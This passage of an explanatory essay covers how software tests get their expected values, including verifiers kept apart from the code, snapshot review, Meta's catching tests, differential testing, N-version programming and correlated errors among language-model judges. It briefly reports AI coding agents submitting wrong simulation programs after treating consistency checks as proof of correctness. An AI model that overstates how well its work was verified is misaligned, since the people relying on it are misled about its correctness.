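This had to be true, because the author copied *Ŝ* from *P*. The shop's real rule, *S*, appears nowhere in the proof. The result may make the bug harder to find, since few people look for mistakes in code that has a proof. If the author had worked from the shop's rule and written "0 if the total is 50 or more", the proof would have failed, and a tool could have returned 50 as a counterexample.

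The same could have happened with Java's square root. Before Java 26, a proof that the function followed its documented rule for scale would have certified the wrong rounding.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe a similar risk when an AI agent writes both a program and its tests. If the agent misreads the specification, the program, tests and expected results can agree with one another and all be wrong. They distinguish whether the program satisfies the specification from whether the specification, together with assumptions about where the program will run, satisfies people's actual needs. A proof that the program satisfies its specification answers only the first question.

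A specification can also be wrong when the code is right. According to an OpenJDK report, a comment in the source code of Java's linked list stated a property that did not always hold. Anyone who copied that comment into a specification could have spent a long time looking for a bug in working code.

### Domain experts and direct measurement

Some rules were never written down, so the tester has to ask someone who knows them. A shop's owner, for example, can point out that the code omits an exception the shop has always made for regular customers, even though no document mentions it. Asking "What should the charge be on an order of 50?" before the owner sees the code's answer probably works better than asking "Is 5 right for an order of 50?", which invites the owner to approve whatever the code did.

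At Meta, Harman and colleagues ask engineers to confirm that each newly generated test should pass. This is a sensible use of a few minutes, but it only works if the engineer checks the test's expected value against something other than the code.

Experts often can't decide whether a program's behaviour is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit of patches that passed a benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Reviewers examined 77 of them and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They were uncertain about the other 51, because a difference from the reference may involve behaviour that nobody specified. "Unknown" is a useful answer in such cases, since forcing a yes or no would mean recording a guess as expected behaviour.

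When the expected value is a fact about the world, people can measure it instead of relying on opinion. Wind readings in Antarctica, for example, exposed an error that GraphCast shared with ERA5, the source of its training data. But no instrument can measure what the shop should charge. Accurate measurements can also mislead when applied to the wrong conditions, as happened when ERA5's program used the noon temperatures from Ethiopia.

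### Writing the tests before seeing the code

An independent source helps less if the tester has already seen the program's answer, as the drop in fault detection from 25% to 14% suggested in the experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis. Sion and April set out a procedure for keeping the two apart:

1. A *verifier*, which may be a person or a model, receives the specification and the names needed to call the program, but not its code.
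2. The verifier writes tests and lists any questions that the specification leaves open.
3. Those tests become fixed. The verifier then reads the code and may add tests, but cannot change the earlier ones.
4. When a test fails, the programmer receives the input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violates, but not the test itself.
5. The programmer fixes the code or disputes the result.

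They tried this on three small online services, each with ten requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its own tests, and a fresh session of the same model acted as the verifier. The researchers then measured how many of 46 deliberately inserted faults each set of tests detected.

| Tests | Faults detected |
| --- | --- |
| The programmer model's own | 85.1% |
| Verifier, specification only | 90.6% |
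| Verifier, specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Verifier, specification first and code afterwards | 95.4% |
| The same two steps with GPT-5.5 as verifier | 85.1% |

The verifier helped mainly by testing things the programmer model had handled correctly but not checked. For example, the documents service used a key to stop a payment from going through twice, and the key had to belong to the user. One fault tied the key to a single login session instead. The programmer model's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all five runs, while the two-step verifier found them in 6 of 10 chances.

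Tests written with the code visible detected more faults than tests written from the specification alone. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, but here the verifier read no faulty code that could mislead it, because Claude's services were correct in every run. The faults were in separate copies of a reference program. The study therefore supports using a fresh verifier, but it can't show whether hiding faulty code helps, and the earlier experiment is better evidence on that. The weaker result with GPT-5.5 comes from a single pair of models, so it doesn't show that using a different company's model is generally a bad idea.

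Hiding the code also helped Claude notice questions the specification left open. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification. When Claude worked from the specification first, it raised two of them, including whether an empty payment key is valid, in at least three of five runs. When it had the code from the start, it never raised either. The code already handles an empty key in some way, so a reader can easily overlook that nobody decided how it should.

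### Storing the source of each expected value

An expected value is easier to judge later if its source is next to it. The shop could write its tests like this:

```
def test_order_of_50():
    # Source: shipping policy, "orders of 50 or more ship free"
    assert shipping(50) == 0

def test_order_of_49():
    # Source: output of the old checkout, not checked against the policy
    assert shipping(49) == 5
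```

If the first test fails, the programmer should suspect the code and can check that the policy still applies. If the second fails, the programmer knows only that something has changed. Here the policy happens to support the recorded value, so someone could check it and replace the comment with a better source.

A citation is most useful when it points to the original source rather than a copy. A test of Java's square root that cited the function's documentation would have repeated the documentation's mistake, whereas citing IEEE 754 or Darcy's old note in the tracker would have given a reviewer a way to find the mistake.

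### Reviewing changes to recorded outputs

Many teams will still record outputs, because writing every expected value by hand takes too long. Jest, a popular JavaScript test framework, can save a component's whole output as a *snapshot* and compare later runs with it. The first run only saves the output, so whatever the code does then becomes the expected result. The same happens if someone deletes the snapshot and runs the test again. When a later run differs, the developer can correct the code or have Jest replace the snapshot.

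Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, found that snapshot tests protect existing behaviour. Test suites that included them detected about 1.3 times as many mutants as the same suites without them. But 17 of the 60 experienced developers they surveyed said the results were hard to review, and 10 mentioned overlooking problems or updating snapshots by accident. One developer wrote that large snapshots end up "ignored or updated without thought". In the paper's example, a test of one slider's position produces a snapshot of about 250 lines. Only about 5% of the developers invited to the survey gave usable answers, so these shares may not be typical.

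Smaller snapshots make it practical to review each change in three steps. First, the developer puts the changed outputs in a separate commit so they don't get lost among code changes. Then the developer gives a reason for each difference, with a link to its source. Finally, a reviewer checks the reason before accepting the new output. For the shop's fix, the reviewer would see a single charge go from 5 to 0, with a link to the shipping policy. If the developer can't explain a difference, the old snapshot should stay until somebody can.

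### Reporting a failing test as a possible defect

A team can also change what its tools do with generated tests that fail. Harman and colleagues distinguish *hardening* tests, which pass now and protect current behaviour from later changes, from *catching* tests, which fail now and may reveal a fault. A catch is *weak* if the test merely fails and *strong* if the failure also reveals a real fault. For the faulty checkout, a test that expects a charge of 0 on an order of 50 is a strong catch. Once the programmer fixes the code, the test passes and can stay in the project as a hardening test.

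Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that looks for catches in changes before engineers merge them. It runs overnight on changes that look risky. Its most successful method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a proposed change, with its title and summary, and infers what the engineer meant to do.
2. The model lists ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
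3. It puts each of these mistakes into a copy of the old code.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty copies.
5. The system runs those tests on the engineer's actual change. Any that fail are weak catches.

A simpler method treats the engineer's change itself as the faulty copy. Becker and colleagues compared both methods with tools that write hardening tests without seeing the change, and with weak catches found by accident during ordinary test generation.

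| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Changes with a weak catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental catches | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | not measured |
| TestGen-LLM, new coverage not required | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, new coverage required | 1,440 | 14 (1.0%) | not measured |
| Hardening tests based on mutants | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Treating the change as faulty | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
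| Inferring the intention and its risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

Most weak catches are false alarms, because engineers usually intend the changes they make to behaviour. Meta used rules and language models to filter out the least promising catches, which reduced human review by about 70%. People then chose which of the rest to report and contacted 41 engineers, who confirmed 8 real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. That is a success rate of 19.5%, although with so few reports the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Meta (2026) tells engineers that such tests need human review only when they catch a bug, but 33 of the 41 reports in this trial did not lead to a confirmed bug.

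Engineers could dismiss those false alarms within a few minutes because Meta sent them a short description of what had changed and asked whether they expected it, rather than giving them a failing test to debug. If the shop's programmer had fixed the checkout under this system, the message might have been "An order of 50 used to be charged 5 and is now charged 0. Is that expected?" Unlike the recorded test's "expected 5, got 0", this wording doesn't imply that the old charge was correct.

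A good report also allows for faults in the test equipment. Sion and April counted 323 of their verifiers' tests as invalid, then found that 282 of them had failed only because the researchers' own program ran them incorrectly. The agents that had written the services received some of these failures as bug reports. One agent was able to dispute the reports because the procedure let it reject a result, and it correctly identified the cause.

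Meta's system still uses the old version of the code as its reference, because it only counts tests that pass on that version. This means it can catch new bugs but not existing ones. For example, if an engineer makes an unrelated change to the shop's faulty checkout, a test that expects free shipping on an order of 50 fails both before and after the change, so the system ignores it. Harman and colleagues argue that teams could adapt catching tests to look for old bugs too. To do that, a team would need an expected value from one of the independent sources, or a check that works without an expected value.

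## What can be checked when no independent answer exists?

When nobody can say what a program's answer should be, a tester can still check whether its outputs fit a general rule, fit one another, match another program's outputs or look plausible beside the rest of the data. A mismatch shows that something is wrong somewhere, but a match is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a defect can produce perfectly consistent outputs.

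### Rules that every answer should obey

In *property-based testing*, a tester writes a property that should hold for every input. A tool then generates many inputs, runs the program on them and reports any that break the property. For the shop, one property is that a larger order never costs more to ship than a smaller one. The tool might draw 1,000 pairs of order totals and check that shipping the larger order in each pair costs no more than shipping the smaller one.

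The faulty checkout passes this test. It charges 5 on orders up to and including 50 and nothing on larger ones, so the charge never rises as orders get larger. The property is still worth checking. If the charge on every whole-number order from 1 to 100 is either 0 or 5, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of charges, and only 101 of them have the property. The test would detect a `<` typed in place of `>`, because large orders would then be charged and small ones would not. But the shop's rule and the faulty version both have the property, so the test cannot distinguish them, however many orders are generated.

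A *metamorphic test* changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. "A larger order never costs more" is one such test, because it compares two charges without requiring the correct value of either. A stricter test uses the shop's rule that orders of 50 "or more" ship free, so an order of exactly 50 should have the same shipping charge as one of 50.01. The faulty checkout charges 5 for the first and nothing for the second, so it fails this test.

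| Check | Faulty checkout | Correct checkout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every charge is 0 or 5 | passes | passes |
| A larger order never costs more to ship | passes | passes |
| An order of 50 pays the same as one of 50.01 | fails | passes |
| Every order of 50 or less pays 5 | passes | fails |

A tool like Daikon could infer the last property from runs of the faulty code. This property is fault-enforcing, whereas the first two are only weak.

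*Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle* (Ibrahimzada, Varli and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical example of the same difference. A function should compute |*x*|(*x* + 2)(*x* − 2), but a misplaced bracket makes it compute |*x*(*x* + 2)(*x* − 2)|. For *x* = 1 the right answer is −3, but the faulty code returns 3. The metamorphic relation *f*(*x*) = *f*(−*x*) holds for both versions, so it can't expose the fault. The faulty code also satisfies the invariant "the output is never negative", which was inferred from its own runs, and the correct version would fail it.

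Neither method can detect a defect that preserves the property. The check on net forces in molecules had the same limit, because errors that cancel leave the sum at zero.

Even a complete property can reveal a bug only if the test inputs trigger it. Suppose the tester uses the shop's whole rule as the property, and the tool draws 1,000 random totals between 0.01 and 100.00. The chance that at least one of them is exactly 50.00 is about 10%. Testers therefore usually add values at and around each boundary by hand.

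Such checks are easy to trust too much. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 trials in which AI agents wrote engineering simulations, checked their own work and still submitted incorrect programs. One recurring mistake was treating generic consistency checks as enough evidence that the numbers were right.

### Comparing two implementations

*Differential testing* runs two implementations on the same inputs and looks for differences. Suppose another programmer, who has read the shop's rule but not its code, writes this:

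```
def shipping_from_rule(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

If the shop compares the two programs on every whole-number order, it finds one difference, at 50. The comparison doesn't show which program is wrong, but it narrows the question to what should happen at 50. A similar difference with GraphCast exposed the false warm mornings in ERA5, and swapping an emulator's parent helped separate copied errors from new ones.

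Comparing two programs cannot detect a mistake that both make in the same way. If the manager's note to both programmers had said "over 50", their programs would give the same result for every order. In 71 of the 249 failed simulation trials, the program and the calculation meant to check it shared an error or an unverified assumption. In one example, the agent's own tests passed but four of five benchmark checks failed.

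The value of a comparison therefore depends on how often two programs are wrong together. If one is wrong on 10% of inputs and the other on 5%, and their failures are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of inputs. If the better program fails only where the other one does, both are wrong on 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ whose errors have correlation ρ,

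P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With ρ = 0.3, both programs are wrong on about 2.5% of inputs. When there are only two answers, as in the shop, programs that are both wrong must agree. Comparing them would then expose only about half of the better program's errors, instead of 90% if the failures were independent.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

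People who wanted very reliable software faced this question in the 1970s and 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. The strongest claims about its reliability depend on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system from the same requirements. The program checks 15 conditions on a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with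 those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. They used each program's own failure rate to find *P*₀, the chance that no program fails on an input, and *P*₁, the chance that exactly one does. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, or about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. An error shared by all 27 programs and the gold program would have gone unnoticed, but counting it could only have strengthened the result.

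About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. This is enough to make programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never meet. Suppose half of the inputs are hard, and each program independently has a 2% chance of failing on an easy input and an 18% chance on a hard one. Each program fails on 10% of inputs overall, so two programs would fail together on 1% of inputs if all inputs were equally hard. Instead, they fail together on 0.04% of easy inputs and 3.24% of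 hard ones, or 1.64% overall.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), which gives their side of the argument.

The critics said that the students had programmed casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults found in those programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

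Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Identical faults also don't always cause shared failures. In their own experiment, four programmers mistakenly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but this made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. They added that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms, which made the programs more alike. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics also rejected independence after an experiment with 20 programs.

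Critics objected that joint failures matter only if the programs give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that a voting system stops working whenever most of its versions fail, even if their wrong answers differ. The objection is stronger for testing, because a tester who compares two programs would notice if they failed in different ways. The 1,255 joint failures therefore probably overstate how many a comparison would have missed.

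The evidence supports Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence. Their figures suggest that extra versions are still useful, and Knight and Leveson never concluded otherwise. The average failure rate was about 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs voting. How much faults overlap between versions also varies from project to project. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes an experiment with 20 programs in which fewer than 12% of 61 faults were correlated across versions. Only two of the shared faults were hard to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

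### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to five AI coding systems running 23 different models. The agents wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent.

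Many of the programs contained the same geometric shortcut. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It removed the isolated mistakes, including those of one program that failed 10,469 times, but not the shared one. The published figures fit a group of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of possible trios would contain at least two of those programs, and 31% of 419 is roughly 131. Almost all the failures that remained after voting therefore seem to come from one misunderstanding.

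Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 contest problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

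### Can one language model check another?

Developers often ask one model to review what another has written, hoping the two will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

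Shared errors also distort scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grading model scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct, while more accurate models scored too low, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the grading model's answer was wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains with the formula

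*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independence predicted 99.99%. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings. On the Colombian law questions, which have definite answers, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%.

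An average correlation between pairs can also hide how often every model fails. Suppose three models answer four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | Models wrong, case 1 | Models wrong, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in case 1 and never in case 2. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that this difference matters in practice. All 67 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were wrong together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17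 questions. The grading also used a fixed answer key, so any error in the key would make every model look wrong.

A checker from a different company can still accept the same false claims as the model it checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using signals read from inside the models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the signals it rose slightly. Much of the overlap depends on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate checker can help more than a less closely related one.

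*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for reviews by two different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by a fresh session of Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A small model from another company did no better than Opus 4.6. Sion and April also gained nothing by using a verifier from another provider.

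Model reviewers do find errors, and a disagreement between two models is a good reason to look more closely. Their agreement, however, should count for much less than agreement between two independent reviewers. Giving a checker different evidence, such as the shop's rule without its code, is probably more useful than adding another model that reads the same code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that conventional analysis tools and formal proofs don't share a model's learned biases, at least for the types of fault they cover.

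Gorbett and colleagues also use contradictions to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask models about a claim and its opposite, such as "an order of 50 ships free" and "an order of 50 pays for shipping". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if both had learned the shop's charges from its faulty log.

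### When accepted programs supply the answers

Programming contests have many accepted submissions, so a test generator can run a new input through one of these programs and record its output as the expected value. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such answers can be trusted.

For each contest problem, a language model wrote up to three test inputs, and a simple program altered them to make six more. One accepted program supplied the expected outputs. The researchers kept the tests that caught the most faulty submissions, then measured how many other faulty submissions those tests caught. Altering the inputs seemed to raise the share caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points.

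They then ran the remaining accepted programs on the chosen tests and removed every test on which any of those programs failed or gave a different answer. After that, altering the inputs changed the result by between −1.5 and +2.2 points. Asking the model for more tests, with the same number of candidate inputs, did 6 to 19 points better than altering the inputs. Checking against one additional accepted program was enough to remove most of the false gain, cutting it to about 4 points.

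The problem was mostly that the altered inputs broke the rules in the problem statement. Suppose the shop's rule covers only positive totals, and a test uses an order of −10. The checkout charges 5, while another programmer's version stops with an error. The generator would count that error as a detected fault, although the requirements don't cover negative totals. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs without seeing what any program had done with them. From their judgements, Liang and colleagues estimate that both reviewers would call 94.4% of all the disputed inputs invalid and 3.6% valid.

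When accepted programs disagree, the input is therefore usually bad, but not always. Deleting every disputed test also deletes some valid ones, which could reveal a bug in an accepted program. Both reviewers considered 18 inputs in the sample valid. Their own answers supported the original reference program in 13 of these cases and a different accepted program in one. The other four were unclear.

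Programs can also agree by accident. Two versions of the shop's checkout could both charge 5 for an order of −10 because −10 is less than 50, even though neither programmer had thought about negative orders. A generator that relies on agreement would then take 5 as the expected value. The reviewers saw only disputed inputs, so the audit can't show how often this happened. A generator should check each input against the written rules before it compares any outputs.

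### Labels that a model finds implausible

The last method is to search the recorded answers for errors. A researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and has it predict the labels in the fifth. The researcher repeats this for each part, then lists the records whose labels the models gave a low probability, and a person reviews them. In 2021, researchers used this kind of search to find wrong labels in the test sets of widely used benchmarks, including the image collection ImageNet.

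The method works well on scattered mistakes. When the shop's clerk mistyped one charge in twenty, 50 of the 1,000 records for orders of exactly 50 showed a charge of 5. A model trained on the log would give that charge a probability of about 5%, so all 50 mistakes would go on the list.

Some recent systems apply the same idea to test results and to claims that models agree on. Ibrahimzada and colleagues describe SEER, a neural network that reads a piece of code and a test with no expected value, and predicts whether the test should pass. It was right 93% of the time on Java projects. It flagged 94% of the tests that should fail, and 86% of the tests it flagged were in fact ones that should fail. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 7.5% of the tests that should pass. About a third of its examples were failures. If only one test in a hundred revealed a bug, then at the same rates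 only about one flagged test in nine would reveal one.

Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true claim, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar datasets, performance fell to 64–66%.

A search for implausible labels can't find a defect that the model has learned to predict. With the original faulty checkout, all 1,000 records for orders of 50 show a charge of 5, so the model predicts 5 and the search flags nothing. A model too coarse to copy the bug, such as the one trained on rounded totals, could reveal it, because the recorded charges on orders of exactly 50 would differ from its predictions. It would also flag a deliberate exception, so a person would still need the shop's rule to tell whether the charge is a bug.

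The search can even flag correct records and miss the wrong ones. Suppose the programmer fixes the checkout, and the log then records ten new orders of 50 with the correct charge of 0, in addition to the 1,000 old ones. A model trained on the whole log gives a charge of 0 a probability of about 1%, so the list contains the ten correct records and none of the wrong ones. If someone deletes them as errors, the log again shows a charge of 5 on every order of 50.
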